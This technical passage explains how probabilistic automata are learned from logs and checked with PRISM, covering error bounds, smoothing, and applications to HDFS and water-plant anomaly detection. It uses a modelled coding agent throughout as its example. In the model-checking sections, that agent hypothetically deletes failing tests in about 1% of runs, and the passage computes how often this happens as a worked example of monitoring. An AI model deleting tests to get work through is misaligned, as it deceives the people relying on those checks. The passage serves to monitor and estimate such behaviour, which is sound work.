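FlexFringe has several settings that change which merges the algorithm considers. One setting restricts the algorithm to the most visited blue node, which greatly reduces the running time because the program compares only that node with the red ones instead of trying every pair. Another lets two blue nodes merge with each other, which can avoid merging a blue node into a red state on weak evidence.

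A third setting rejects any merge that would add a new transition to a red state. It would have prevented the impossible early submission in the model learned from twenty runs, because the merge that caused it gives the start state a new submit transition. If a red state has few visits, the rule can reject correct merges, because the agent may not yet have taken one of its possible steps there.

For rare nodes and rare activities, the program has three separate minimum counts. On PAutomaC, Verwer and Hammerschmidt used these values:

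- A node needs 25 visits before the algorithm tries to merge it with a red state.
- During folding, the program tests a pair of nodes only if both have at least 15 visits, and otherwise merges them without a test.
- An activity needs 10 occurrences at a node to have its own test. The program pools the rarer ones.

The first number must be larger than the second. Otherwise some nodes that are too rare to test become candidates for merging, and they will merge with anything.

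Pooling can hide differences. In an example from Verwer and Hammerschmidt, two nodes have 20 visits each, and five activities follow them with these counts:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First node | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Second node | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

The nodes are clearly different, but ALERGIA would merge them at α = 0.05, because no single frequency differs by more than 0.40 and the threshold is 0.61. Pooling every activity that has a count below 5 at either node makes the difference even harder to detect, because both pools then contain 20 occurrences and look identical.

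FlexFringe instead builds one pool from the activities that are rare at the first node and another from those that are rare at the second. The counts are then 4 against 20 in one pool and 20 against 4 in the other, a difference of 0.80, so the test separates the nodes. With a minimum count of 10, the value used for PAutomaC, all five activities would be rare at both nodes and go into both pools, and the difference would disappear again. For software logs, Verwer and Hammerschmidt suggest a minimum of 1, so that the test depends mainly on whether an activity occurs at all. That seems a better starting point for agent logs too, because many of their nodes have few visits.

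### Smoothing

If even one test trace uses a transition that the model lacks, the cross-entropy is infinite. Smoothing avoids this by giving unseen steps a small probability. The simplest method, Laplace smoothing, adds 1 to the count of every activity at every state.

Smoothing has a large effect at rarely visited states. Suppose an abstraction has 24 activities and the agent has visited a state 30 times, always continuing with one of the same two activities. After smoothing, the other 22 activities together have a probability of 22/54, or 41%. With 3,000 visits, they would have 0.7%. A difference in cross-entropy between two machines may therefore be due more to the smoothing than to their states.

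To avoid this problem, the PAutomaC organisers let contestants see the test traces in advance, without their probabilities, so that they could set a minimum probability for each one. Verwer and Hammerschmidt used Laplace smoothing for their PAutomaC results but turned it off in an example of anomaly detection, where a probability of zero marks a trace as unusual. An engineer who wants to compute the probability of a forbidden action should know whether smoothing is on. If it is, the computed probability may be positive even though the log contains no such action, and its size will depend on the amount added to each count.

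### The size of the activity set

Adding activities to the abstraction preserves more distinctions but makes each one harder to detect. Suppose that ten activities are equally likely after one state and ten different ones are equally likely after another. A person could tell the states apart after a few visits, but ALERGIA compares the activities one at a time, and each one's frequency differs by only 0.1. At α = 0.05, it therefore needs about 740 visits to each state. If each state had a single activity of its own, eight visits to each would be enough.

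The PAutomaC results fit this explanation. The 1994 version of ALERGIA beat the 3-gram baseline on all eight deterministic problems with 10 or fewer activities, but lost on seven of the eight with 13 or more. Verwer and colleagues found a similar limit for Llorens's version, which worked best with fewer than 18 activities. It clearly lost to Gibbs sampling on three deterministic problems, all with 20,000 training traces and at least 20 activities. On another problem with 20 activities but 100,000 traces, it came within 0.01 of the lowest possible score.

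Better handling of rare counts removes most of this disadvantage. FlexFringe's improved ALERGIA was within 1% of the lowest possible score on all eight deterministic problems with 13 or more activities. But it had at least 20,000 traces for each problem, and a developer with 200 runs and 24 activities has much less data.

Cross-entropy and Akaike's criterion can't be used to choose the activity set, because both fall automatically as activities are combined. If everything were a single activity, every next step would be perfectly predictable. The choice has to depend on what the model is for. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) start with only the distinctions that appear in the property they want to check, then refine the abstraction.

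## Checking properties of a learned model

Probabilistic model checking computes the exact probability that a machine has a stated property. That probability may not be exact for the agent the machine models.

### Writing a property as a query

The tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking* lists several programs that check properties of probabilistic models, including PRISM and Storm. Their users write properties in temporal logic, a notation for stating what happens during a run and in what order. Its main operators are F ("eventually"), G ("always"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). An older logic, CTL, can state that every path from a state reaches some goal, or that at least one path does. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces "every" and "at least one" with a probability, as *A framework for computing upper bounds in passive learning settings* (2025) explains.

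In the notation of PRISM, the probability that the coding agent submits within two tests is

```
P=? [ F<=5 "submitted" ]
```

The limit is five steps because the longest run that qualifies is edit, test, edit, test, submit. If the agent also did other things between tests, the step limit would no longer work as a limit on tests, and the engineer would have to count the tests separately. The PRISM manual shows how to add a small module that records when an action happens without changing the behaviour of the rest of the model.

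Replacing `=?` with a bound such as `>=0.72` turns the query into a yes-or-no question. That is risky with a learned model. The true probability is exactly 0.72, so an estimate of 0.719 would change the answer from yes to no.

A second operator, R, computes expected values. If each test has a reward of 1, the query `R{"tests"}=? [ F "submitted" ]` returns the mean number of tests before submission.

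### From the query to equations

For a query with a step limit, the model checker works backwards from the goal. A state's probability of reaching the goal within k steps is the average of its successors' probabilities of reaching it within k − 1 steps, weighted by the transition probabilities. In the correct six-state machine, the agent submits in one step from the later-test state with probability 0.6, so it submits within two steps from the later-edit state with probability 0.6. The probability of submitting within three steps from the first-test state is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The first two steps of a run are certain, so the probability of submitting within five steps from the start state is also 0.72.

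Without a step limit there is no last step to work back from, and the model checker solves linear equations instead. Suppose the agent sometimes deletes a failing test. After each later test it submits with probability 0.60, deletes the test with probability 0.01 and returns to editing with probability 0.39. The query `P=? [ F "deleted" ]` gives these equations, where x is the probability of ever reaching a deletion:

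x(later test) = 0.01 + 0.39 · x(later edit)

x(later edit) = x(later test)

x(first test) = 0.7 · x(later edit)

The first two equations give 0.01/0.61, or 0.0164, and the third gives 0.0115, so the agent deletes a test in a little over 1% of runs. Before solving them, the model checker sets x to 1 for the goal and to 0 for every state that cannot reach it, such as "submitted". Without that step, the equation for "submitted" would be x = x, which any number satisfies.

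Similar equations give expected values. In the original machine without deletions, the mean number of tests from the later-test state onwards, m, satisfies m = 1 + 0.4m, so m ≈ 1.67. The mean number from the first test onwards is 1 + 0.7 × 1.67 ≈ 2.17.

In a Markov decision process, each equation uses the input that gives the highest or lowest probability instead of averaging over inputs. For the coding agent that submits with probability 0.9 after "finish" and 0.2 after "keep going", the probability of submitting within two tests is at most 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, if users say "finish" both times, and at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, if they say "keep going" both times.

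Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes longer patterns within a single run, for example that after reading a password, the agent always asks for confirmation before contacting an outside server. The model checker builds an automaton that tracks the pattern, runs it in step with the model, and again computes the probability of reaching certain states.

### Two machines, five queries

The table compares the correct machine with the Markov chain that has a single test state.

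| Query | Correct machine | One test state |
|---|---|---|
| Submits after the first test | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Submits within two tests | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Submits within three tests | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Mean number of tests | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| Mean number of further tests after the first return to editing | 1.67 | 2.17 |

The near-match at two tests is a coincidence, because the chain's errors at the first and second tests almost cancel. If the agent's later submission rate were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the same merge would give 0.81 for this query, but the right answer would be 0.93.

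The chain matches the mean number of tests because its submission rate is the number of submissions divided by the number of tests. Its mean number of tests per submission therefore equals the average in the log, whatever the agent does. An engineer who checked only this query would find no fault with the chain and would miss that it is wrong by half about the first test. The last row matters for monitoring, which usually means predicting what an agent will do from its present state. The chain overestimates the remaining work in that case by 30%.

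### Small errors and long loops

Even if a learned model has the right states, a small error in a transition probability can cause a large error in a property computed from the model. Suppose an agent checks once a second whether a software build has finished. Each check finds a successful build with probability 0.001 and a failed one with probability 0.001, and otherwise the agent checks again. The probability that it eventually finds a successful build is 0.5. If the learned probabilities are 0.0005 and 0.0015 respectively, each is within 0.0005 of the true value, but the computed probability of success is 0.25.

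A log could easily produce those rates. Eight runs contain about 4,000 checks, but only eight of those checks give evidence about whether builds succeed. In about one log in seven, two or fewer of the eight builds would succeed. If none did, the model would have no transition to success, and the computed probability of success would be zero.

Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020), in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*, analyse a three-state chain of this kind and measure how much any given chain can amplify errors. They consider all the states from which the goal is still possible but not yet reached. From each one, they compute the probability that the matter is settled within ℓ steps, either because the chain reaches the goal or because it enters a state that cannot lead there. The lowest of these probabilities is the chain's conditioning, written Cond. If the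 errors in the transition probabilities out of any one state add up to at most η, and the learned chain has the same set of transitions as the true one, the error in the probability of reaching the goal is less than

ℓ · η / Cond.

The bound holds because each block of ℓ steps can add an error of at most ℓη, and at most a fraction 1 − Cond of the runs are still undecided after it and can add more. For the build-checking agent, ℓ is 1, Cond is 0.002 and η is 0.001, so the bound is 0.5. The actual error was 0.25. For the coding agent that sometimes deletes tests, ℓ is 3 and Cond is 0.3, so η can be amplified at most 10 times, compared with 500 times for the build-checking agent. Agents that poll, retry or wait are therefore much harder to model accurately than agents whose runs end after a few rounds.

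### Guarantees for chains with known states

Bazille and colleagues use this result to calculate how many observations guarantee a given accuracy. They assume that the engineer already knows the states, but state merging has to discover them, so their figures leave out the observations needed to do that.

Their cheaper guarantee covers a single property, the probability that a failure occurs before the system returns to its start. For an agent, this could be the probability that a run includes a forbidden action. The engineer cuts each trace at the first failure and estimates every transition probability by its frequency. For an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

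n ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ) · [¼ − (|½ − p| − ⅔ε)²]

traces, where p is the observed share of traces with a failure. With ε and δ both at 0.05 and p near one half, that is about 735 runs. The number of states does not appear in the formula. Bazille and colleagues applied the method to benchmark systems with up to 1.7 quadrillion states, most of which no run ever visited, and needed between 506 and 38,000 runs for an error of 0.01 with 99.9% confidence.

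The proof uses the fact that, for this type of property, the probability computed from the learned chain always equals the share of traces in which the failure occurred. The learned chain is therefore exactly as accurate as counting. The two are equal because every trace that enters an intermediate state also leaves it, so the counts balance and solving the equations gives back the original proportion. This doesn't require the agent to be a Markov chain over the chosen states, so it holds even when states are badly merged, as long as the failure has its own state. It also explains why the single-test chain gave the correct mean number of tests.

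The second guarantee covers all CTL properties, including any the engineer thinks of only after learning. It requires more knowledge and much more data. The engineer must know which transitions are possible, though not their probabilities, and must smooth the estimates so that no possible transition gets probability zero. Each state needs (1.1 · B)² times as many visits as it would take to estimate its own transition probabilities to within ε. B is the largest value of ℓ/Cond over all possible goals, leaving out states that are certain to reach the goal.

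For the coding agent that sometimes deletes tests, B is 10. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the guarantee takes about 25,000 runs, while checking any single failure property takes fewer than 200. The table shows how many steps Bazille and colleagues' program observed, at the same accuracy, before it could stop on five test systems.

| System | States | One failure property | All CTL properties |
|---|---|---|---|
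| Small chain with 4 transitions | 3 | 191 | 1,463 |
| Small chain with 7 transitions | 3 | 991 | 4,159 |
| Fully connected chain | 30 | 2,753 | 8,404 |
| Fully connected chain | 200 | 18,335 | 79,823 |
| Failure and repair of nine components | 64 | 1,386 | 1,872,863 |

On the first four systems, the stronger guarantee needs between three and eight times as many steps. On the last, it needs over a thousand times as many, because some properties concern what happens after all nine components have failed. The program must observe that rare state often to learn what follows it, but can conclude that the state is rare without ever observing it. Other systems can be much worse. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) found values of B between 10⁷ and 10⁸ for simulated self-driving cars and used the guarantee for a single property instead.

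No amount of data gives a guarantee for all LTL properties at once. *Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective* gives the example of a fair coin whose learned model is slightly off. Suppose the model gives heads a probability of 0.51, and the property is that more than 50.5% of the first 100,000 tosses are heads. The true probability of this property is below 0.1%, but its probability under the model is above 99.9%. More data would reduce the model's error, but a similar gap would reappear for some property of a longer series of tosses. The convergence theorem in the same paper therefore holds for each LTL property separately, and a log that is large enough for one property may be too small for another.

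### Whether learning beats counting

Statistical model checking estimates a property's probability as the share of traces that satisfy it, so it needs no learned model. Two studies from 2016 compared this approach with checking a learned model and came to different conclusions.

*Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective* used a simulated slot machine. The player spins one of three reels at a time, or presses a stop button that either ends the game or grants two more spins. The machine has 103 states with three rounds and 161 with five. IOALERGIA learned a model from games played with random inputs, and PRISM computed the highest achievable probability of each of 61 properties on that model. PRISM also ran the queries on the unmerged prefix tree, as a proxy for estimating the probabilities by counting. The table shows how many of the 61 answers were wrongly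 0 or 1.

| Symbols in the log | Three rounds: tree | Three rounds: learned model | Five rounds: tree | Five rounds: learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 12 | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| 40,000 | 9 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| 320,000 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The paper attributes the difference to a smoothing effect. Merging combines pieces of different traces, so the model can give a positive probability to a sequence that isn't in the log. For six properties with true probabilities between 0.002 and 0.03, the tree's estimate was 0 and the learned model's was close to the true value.

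Smoothing can also introduce errors. One property of the five-round game had a true probability of 1, which the tree estimated correctly, but the learned models gave between 0.95 and 0.99 even on large logs. Some impossible events in the three-round game got probabilities of up to 0.01. Both methods overestimated the maximum probability that a five-round game lasts at least nine steps. The true value is 0.5, but every estimate from 40,000 and 320,000 symbols was above 0.9, probably because taking a maximum over inputs selects those whose estimates happened to be highest in the data.

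The benefit of merging also depended on the merge parameter. With a million symbols from the three-round game, the tree had an average error (a Kullback-Leibler divergence) of 0.012, not counting two properties with infinite error. The model learned with the parameter at 0.5 had an average error of 0.0048. With the parameter at 0.01, the model had only 80 states and an average error of 0.013.

Learning had a clearer advantage on the paper's second system, a cluster of computers that break down and get repaired. Models learned from about 400 traces had an average error on over 600 random properties of 0.015 for the version with 200 states and 0.053 for the version with 968. The trees' errors were 0.037 and 0.164. Part of this gap comes from the comparison itself, because a tree contains no information about times after its traces end.

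Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) were more sceptical in *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* They tested six systems from PRISM's benchmark collection, including protocols for electing a leader and signing contracts, along with randomly generated chains. They gave each method the same amount of time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, rather than the same number of traces, and measured the error relative to the true probability. Statistical model checking was significantly more accurate than either of the two learners. Learning worked well on small systems, such as random chains with eight states, but its estimates could be far off on larger ones. The errors also sometimes rose again as the amount of data grew, so a user could not tell which estimate to trust.

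The leader-election protocol shows how merging causes such errors. The true probability of electing a leader within L rounds rises in jumps as L increases. In the learned model it rose smoothly, so the answers for three, four and five rounds were badly wrong, while simulation agreed with the true values. On another protocol, the property was so rare that no trace satisfied it. The learned models gave it probability zero, even with smoothing, and so did counting the traces that satisfied it.

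The two learners were AALERGIA and Wang and colleagues' own evolutionary algorithm, which needs no merge parameter. AALERGIA's users normally choose this parameter with a search for the best Bayesian information criterion score. The search assumes that the score has a single peak, but Wang and colleagues found that it can rise and fall repeatedly as the parameter changes. Their algorithm searches over the merges directly. Each candidate assigns every node of the prefix tree to a state, and only nodes with the same last activity can share a state. The algorithm combines and randomly alters the candidates with the best scores, then allows one more state and repeats until the extra state brings no improvement. It was usually more accurate than AALERGIA when given the same time, especially with 20 minutes or more.

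The stopping rule can end the search too early, as it would for the coding agent. Starting from one state per activity, the algorithm would have to split both the edit state and the test state to represent the difference between first and later tests. Splitting only one of them doesn't improve the fit, so the algorithm would stop at the single-test chain, even though the six-state machine has a better score.

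The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because one compared the methods on equal data and the other on equal time. Simulating a protocol run takes almost no time, so in 30 minutes a simulator can produce a huge number of runs while a learner is still merging states. Wang and colleagues are right that anyone who can run the system quickly and has only one property to check should count how often it holds. For failure properties, Bazille and colleagues' identity shows that a chain estimated from the same traces could not do better than counting.

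Agent runs are slow and expensive, so the comparison on equal data better reflects the situation of an engineer with a fixed log. In that situation, learning helps most with events too rare to appear in the log. The coding agent needs more than nine tests in 0.7 × 0.4⁸ of its runs, or about 1 in 2,200. A log of 200 runs would probably contain no such run, and counting would then give an estimate of zero. The six-state machine gives about the right answer, although sampling error in the 0.4 could easily change it by a factor of two. The accuracy of this smoothed estimate depends on the model's states, and the single-test chain gives 0.0038, which is eight times too high.

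Learning also saves time when there are many queries. Checking all 61 slot-machine properties took several hours on the largest trees and a few seconds on the learned model. PRISM handles large trees badly, so statistical model checking is a fairer comparison. The paper estimates that learning takes about as long as one round of statistical model checking, after which further queries take almost no time. The time saved matters little for a log of a few hundred agent runs, since a program can scan them all in moments.

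Finally, some systems cannot be restarted, so counting independent runs is impossible. Wang and colleagues learned models of simulated gene networks and a water-treatment plant from single long recordings. They report mean squared errors below 4 × 10⁻⁶ in the long-run probability of each state for the gene networks. This is less accurate than it sounds, because the probabilities themselves are small. The largest network has 1,024 states, so the average probability is only about 0.001, and the typical error on the longest recording was about a fifth of that.

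### From the model to the agent

PRISM can prove that a learned model never reaches a forbidden state, but the proof applies to the agent only if the model includes every transition the agent can make. For example, if none of 200 logged runs contains a deletion, a model learned without smoothing gives deletion a probability of zero. At the 95% level, the log is still compatible with deletions in up to 1.5% of runs, which would be 150 of the next 10,000.

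The model checker cannot detect this, because it has access only to the model. It also cannot detect a wrong merge, an abstraction that gives harmless and harmful actions the same label, or a change in the agent's users since the log was made. A positive probability can also come from an error in the model. For the machine learned from twenty runs, a model checker would have reported a positive probability of submitting before any edit, which the agent never does.

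An engineer can check the answers for common events by counting those events in the log. The single-test chain gives a probability of 0.46 for submission after the first test, but this happens in only 60 of the 200 logged runs, or 0.30. The gap is five standard errors, so the chain must be wrong. Checking the probability of submission within two tests, or the mean number of tests, would not have revealed the problem, so it helps to compare several queries with step limits, preferably on runs that the learner did not use. An engineer cannot check events that are too rare to count this way, and the accuracy of those answers depends entirely on whether the learned states are right.

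## Reported uses on software and cyber-physical systems

Researchers have long applied automata learning to logs from ordinary software and industrial plants. Most of these studies measure how well the learned model detects anomalies, and some describe what people learned from the model's diagram. Very few compare a probability computed from the model with the same probability in the real system.

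### Failures in a distributed file system

The Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS) stores large files across many computers, and researchers often use its logs to test anomaly detectors. Verwer and Hammerschmidt learned models from 4,855 normal traces, less than 1% of those in the dataset, with 50 kinds of log message as the activities. Learning took less than a second. They tested the models on 553,366 other normal traces and 16,838 abnormal ones.

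Their detector raises an alarm if a trace contains a step for which the model has no transition or ends in a state where no training trace ended. The table compares three automata with DeepLog, a detector based on neural networks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of abnormal traces detected).

| Model | False alarms | Missed abnormal traces | F1 |
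|---|---|---|---|
| Akaike's criterion, rare nodes set aside | 11,677 | 8 | 0.74 |
| Akaike's criterion, rare nodes included | 4,132 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Likelihood-ratio test at a significance level of 10⁻¹⁵ | 330 | 624 | 0.97 |
| DeepLog | 833 | 619 | 0.96 |

The automaton with the best F1 is the hardest to read. The algorithm merges almost everything at this extreme significance level, and Verwer and Hammerschmidt think the resulting model includes behaviour that the system cannot produce, such as endless repetitions of one message. The model also missed 624 abnormal traces, compared with one for the second model. They chose this significance level after studying the false alarms on the test traces, so the F1 of 0.97 may be slightly too high.

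The scores also depend on how common failures are. About 3% of the test traces were abnormal. If only 0.1% were, about 12% of the second model's alarms would be correct, compared with 62% for the third model.

Like replay fitness, this detector only checks whether a probability is zero. The HDFS results are therefore good evidence that the models have most of the right transitions, but they don't show whether the probabilities are accurate. The same detector would fail to distinguish the tau2-bench agents' successful runs from their failed ones, because both used the same transitions.

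One group of false alarms came from a transition that was missing from the training data. All 1,257 training traces that reached the state after messages 22 and 5 continued with another 5. In the test data, 63 of the 139,761 traces that began with 22 and 5 continued with 11. Verwer and Hammerschmidt argue that something so rare deserves an alarm, even though the dataset labels these traces as normal. At that rate, however, 1,257 visits would more likely than not include no such step. A transition absent from more than a thousand training visits may therefore still occur regularly in a larger sample.

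Control networks also suit this kind of detector, because their machines repeatedly exchange the same messages. Havlena, Matoušek and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate Automata-Based Detection of Cyber Threats in Smart Grid Communication*, learned probabilistic automata from normal messages in electricity networks. Their method raised fewer false alarms than an earlier automata-based method and gave the operator more details about each anomaly.

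### A timed automaton for a water tank

The Secure Water Treatment testbed in Singapore is a small working plant that purifies about five gallons of water a minute. *Using Datasets from Industrial Control Systems for Cyber Security Research and Education* (Lin, Verwer and colleagues, 2020) describes the testbed's main dataset, which contains readings from 51 sensors and actuators (such as pumps and valves) for every second of 11 days. The plant ran normally for the first seven days, and researchers carried out 36 attacks on it during the last four.

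*TABOR* (Lin, Adepu and colleagues, 2018) describes an anomaly detector for this plant built from timed automata and Bayesian networks. A *timed automaton* also accounts for how long each activity lasts. In the version used in *TABOR*, a transition has a range of permitted durations, and the same activity can lead to different states depending on its duration. *Intelligent control systems* (Lin, 2019) explains the method in detail.

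Lin first divided the plant into 16 sub-processes, each with one main sensor and the actuators near it. For the first tank, the program smooths the water level, cuts it into stretches with a steady trend, and sorts these into four activities: slow rise, quick rise, constant and quick fall. One cycle of the tank then becomes

slow rise (2,520 seconds), quick rise (540), constant (540), quick fall (660),

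which is 71 minutes in total.

The learning algorithm, RTI+, builds a prefix tree in which every transition initially permits any duration found in the data. It can then merge two states or split a transition into one for shorter durations and one for longer durations, each with its own subtree. It uses a likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level for both decisions, and splits a transition if the data after short and long durations differ significantly.

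The automaton for the first tank has eleven states, plus a sink state for sequences too rare to model. From the start state, a slow rise of 601 to 2,460 seconds leads to one state and a slow rise of 2,461 to 2,640 seconds leads to another. In Lin's example recording, successive slow rises last 2,520, 2,460 and 2,460 seconds, so the boundary between these ranges separates rises that differ by only a minute.

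The plant may have two control modes that differ in this way, but the test was also too likely to find a difference. Each training sequence covers two cycles and shares one with the next sequence, so most cycles appear twice, and the test treats the copies as independent evidence. If every cycle appeared exactly twice, a split that added one parameter would have a false-positive rate of about 17% instead of 5%.

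Estimating the delays also takes many observations. Dengler and colleagues cite a general bound on how far the observed distribution of a delay can be from the true one. Keeping the error to at most 0.1 at every duration, with 95% confidence, requires 185 observations of each transition. The most frequent transition in the tank's automaton has 82, which gives an error of up to 0.15, and a transition with five could have an error of up to 0.61.

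Dengler and colleagues use active learning. Their program first learns a machine's logical structure through queries, then finds an efficient series of inputs that triggers every transition often enough to measure its delay. Across a range of benchmarks, this took fewer inputs than repeating every query. They also tried it on a relational database. But the method assumes that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, which is not true of an agent that samples its actions. They also point out that passive state merging for timed systems does not guarantee the correct structure.

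Timing data can reveal states that the activities alone would not. Dengler and colleagues show that two states can produce identical outputs for all inputs and still have different delays. For example, if a coding agent's tests always took longer after a certain kind of edit, a timed model could distinguish the state after such an edit from the state after other edits, even if the agent's next actions were the same.

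### What detected the attacks

TABOR detected 24 of the 36 attacks. On the same data, a neural network had detected 13 and a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) had detected 20. Lin reports that TABOR's overall F1 was about 2 to 3% higher than theirs. The abstract of *TABOR* says the method has better precision, but Lin's thesis says it produced slightly more false positives than the other two methods and attributes its advantage to recall.

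These totals do not show what the automata contributed, because TABOR has two other components. Its Bayesian network is a table of which sensor trends occurred with which actuator positions in training, and it raises an alarm for any other combination, such as a quick fall in the water level while the valve and the pump are both closed. Simple range checks raise an alarm if a reading is too extreme or an actuator is in a position that never occurred in training. TABOR accepts every alarm from the range checks, but it accepts an alarm from an automaton only if the Bayesian network raises one too.

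Lin also tested each component separately. These are the results for the first tank, where a false alarm is one that overlaps no attack:

| Component | Attacks detected | False alarms | Share of attack time covered | Alarm time outside attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed automaton | 26 | 7 | 87% | 53 hours |
| Bayesian network | 5 | 0 | 2% | 10 minutes |
| Range checks | 5 | 0 | 6% | 21 minutes |
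| All three combined | 9 | 0 | 8% | 31 minutes |

The timed automaton alone would be useless to an operator, because it gave a false alarm for more than half of the four days. After one unexpected step, it stays in alarm until the sequence ends, which can be over two hours later.

For this tank, the Bayesian network and the range checks would have produced the same combined result without the automaton. TABOR requires both the automaton and the Bayesian network to raise an alarm, so the automaton can only cancel the network's alarms. Lin learned automata for four of the 16 sub-processes, and the Bayesian network raised no false alarms in any of the four. In one, the automaton cancelled a correct detection.

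The other 12 sub-processes have chemical or pressure sensors, whose signals were too irregular for this method, so Lin used only range checks there. In the results for each sub-process, those checks alone found 12 of the 24 attacks. TABOR's score therefore doesn't show that the learned timed automata detect attacks. The best evidence for them comes from a tank in the plant's fourth stage, where the automaton alone detected three attacks with no false alarms and 14 minutes of alarm time outside the attacks.

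Brouwer (2020), in *Learning Timed Mealy Machines of the Physical Processes*, built a detector by inferring timed machines, with separate inputs and outputs, from the sensor and actuator readings of an industrial control system. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Control System Attack Detection Model*, built one that combines timed automata with a Bayesian network, as TABOR does.

A much simpler model can do well at this kind of task. Lin and colleagues describe a university course in which 51 groups of students looked for attacks in data from a simulated water network. One group combined a Markov model with principal component analysis, a standard way to reduce many signals to a few. The group's score would have placed fourth in an international competition on the same data.

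### What people learned from the diagrams

The HDFS model was more informative as a diagram than as a detector. Verwer and Hammerschmidt could tell from its shape that some processes run in parallel. For instance, message 22 can come before, during or after a series of three 5s.

They also found a pattern that would be hard to notice in the raw log. Midway through most traces, the messages 9, 11 and 26 appear in varying order. The closing sequence follows immediately in 2,519 of 4,375 cases (58%) when the last of these messages is a 26, but in only 361 of 1,106 cases (33%) when it is a 9. The algorithm gave the two situations separate states, as it did for the coding agent's first and later tests. The evidence for separating them is strong, since the proportions differ by 0.25 and ALERGIA's threshold for these counts would be 0.06 at α = 0.05. The learned frequencies are therefore useful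 for understanding the system even though the anomaly detector does not use them.

The diagram also shows a path that skips the busiest states in the middle of the process, though only two training traces took it. Verwer and Hammerschmidt concluded that the algorithm had probably made a bad merge, which they could not have found from the F1 score.

Parallel processes make such diagrams large, because a deterministic automaton needs a state for every combination of progress. Suppose three occurrences of message 26 can interleave freely with three pairs of messages 11 and 9. The first process has four possible stages and the second has seven, so the automaton needs 28 states. A Petri net, a diagram in which several parts can be active at once, can represent the two processes separately. But process-mining methods that learn Petri nets are worse at learning counting rules, such as that message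 5 occurs exactly three times.

State merging also can't infer an order that is missing from the training traces. From the orders abc, cba, bac and cab, a person would probably guess that a, b and c can occur in any order, but the algorithm does not add acb. This caused some of the false alarms on HDFS. In one case, a normal trace reached a state that only 20 training traces had visited and then continued with message 26, for which that state had no transition. The missing transition should probably have led to a state with 634 visits, which the automaton reaches if the last two messages come in the opposite order.

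For the water plant, Lin and colleagues could trace the first tank's normal cycle as a loop in the automaton. The water level rises slowly and then quickly, stays constant, and falls quickly as the tank supplies the next stage. This cycle matches the tank's function. Each alarm is also tied to a particular sensor and step, which they could compare with the published description of each attack.

In both cases, the researchers who had learned the diagram also interpreted it, and the evidence that it was useful is their own account. A stronger test would compare how well engineers diagnose the same fault with and without the diagram.

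Lin's thesis also models human decision-makers. Lin learned a timed automaton from recordings of drivers following other cars on a motorway, grouped the common sequences of states, and used the result to build a cruise controller that drives more like a person. In another chapter, Lin translates a model of this kind into a hybrid automaton, in which each state has its own equations for continuous quantities such as speed, and analyses it with SpaceEx, a model checker for hybrid systems.

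In *Inferring DFAs from Log Traces Using Community Detection*, Brandirali and colleagues tried a different way to simplify prefix trees, using server logs from XRP, a blockchain payment network. Their method groups nodes that are likely to follow each other. The resulting models were hardly smaller than the prefix trees and recognised no new traces. The researchers call the results exploratory and blame technical problems in part, but the grouping rule itself seems unsuitable. In the coding agent's tree, a test always follows an edit, so this rule would treat the two as the closest possible pair. State merging keeps them apart because different things happen after them.

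### Computing the risk of an empty tank

Most reported uses neglect probabilities. The main exception is the learning, abstraction and refinement (LAR) method of Wang and colleagues, who used it to estimate the probability that the plant's raw-water tank runs too low. For safety, they used a simulator rather than the plant itself. The simulator combines a translation of the plant's control software with equations for the water.

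The main obstacle was the abstraction. Most of the 51 logged variables are decimal numbers, so every reading is different, and without an abstraction the learners found nothing to merge. Using only the condition in the property ("the tank is too low" or "it is not") lost so much information that every learned model gave the event a probability of 1. LAR looks for an abstraction between these extremes by adding one distinction at a time:

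1. It labels every log entry by whether the property's condition holds, then learns a Markov chain with AALERGIA.
2. PRISM computes the probability of the unwanted event. If this is within the permitted bound, LAR stops and returns the chain.
3. Otherwise, LAR takes a set of paths from the chain whose total probability exceeds the bound. It then runs the real system until a statistical test shows whether these paths are really that likely.
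4. If they are, LAR reports a violation. If they aren't, the abstraction is too coarse, and LAR finds the transition whose probability in the chain exceeds its frequency in the log by the most.
5. It compares the original log entries that led to this transition with those that did not. A support vector machine finds a simple numerical condition that separates the two groups. LAR adds the condition to the abstraction and starts again.

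One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a protocol that hides who sent a message by passing it between users. The property is the probability that an attacker observes the true sender more than once. LAR added a condition that separates the protocol's final round from earlier ones. The distinction matters because an attacker who has observed nothing before the final round can no longer observe the sender twice. For the coding agent, a condition such as "more than one edit so far" would similarly separate the first test from later ones.

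The protocol has a known model, so its true probabilities are available. LAR's six-state chains gave probabilities within 0.03 of the true values for versions of the protocol with 8,000 to two million states. LAR was less accurate on one version of an electronic circuit, where it gave a probability of 0.15 and the true value was 0.27.

For the water plant, Wang and colleagues estimated the true probability from long simulations and set the bound 20% above it. The last column of the table shows the result when they kept LAR's final abstraction but learned from about five times as much data.

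| Plant configuration | Simulated probability | States | LAR's estimate | Estimate with more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.17 | 274 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.14 | 930 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Third | 0.33 | 974 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

The estimates have the right order of magnitude, and a coarse abstraction could not have produced them. But the close match in the second configuration was partly luck, because more data moved the estimate away from the simulated value. The logs contained 20,000 steps, so a chain with 930 states had only about 21 visits per state. Such chains are also far too large for an engineer to read.

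In the third configuration, LAR's estimate was about a third too low. The procedure cannot correct an underestimate, because it runs the real system only when the chain exceeds the bound and otherwise gives the chain to the user unchecked. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this by treating a positive result as conditional on the chain being correct.

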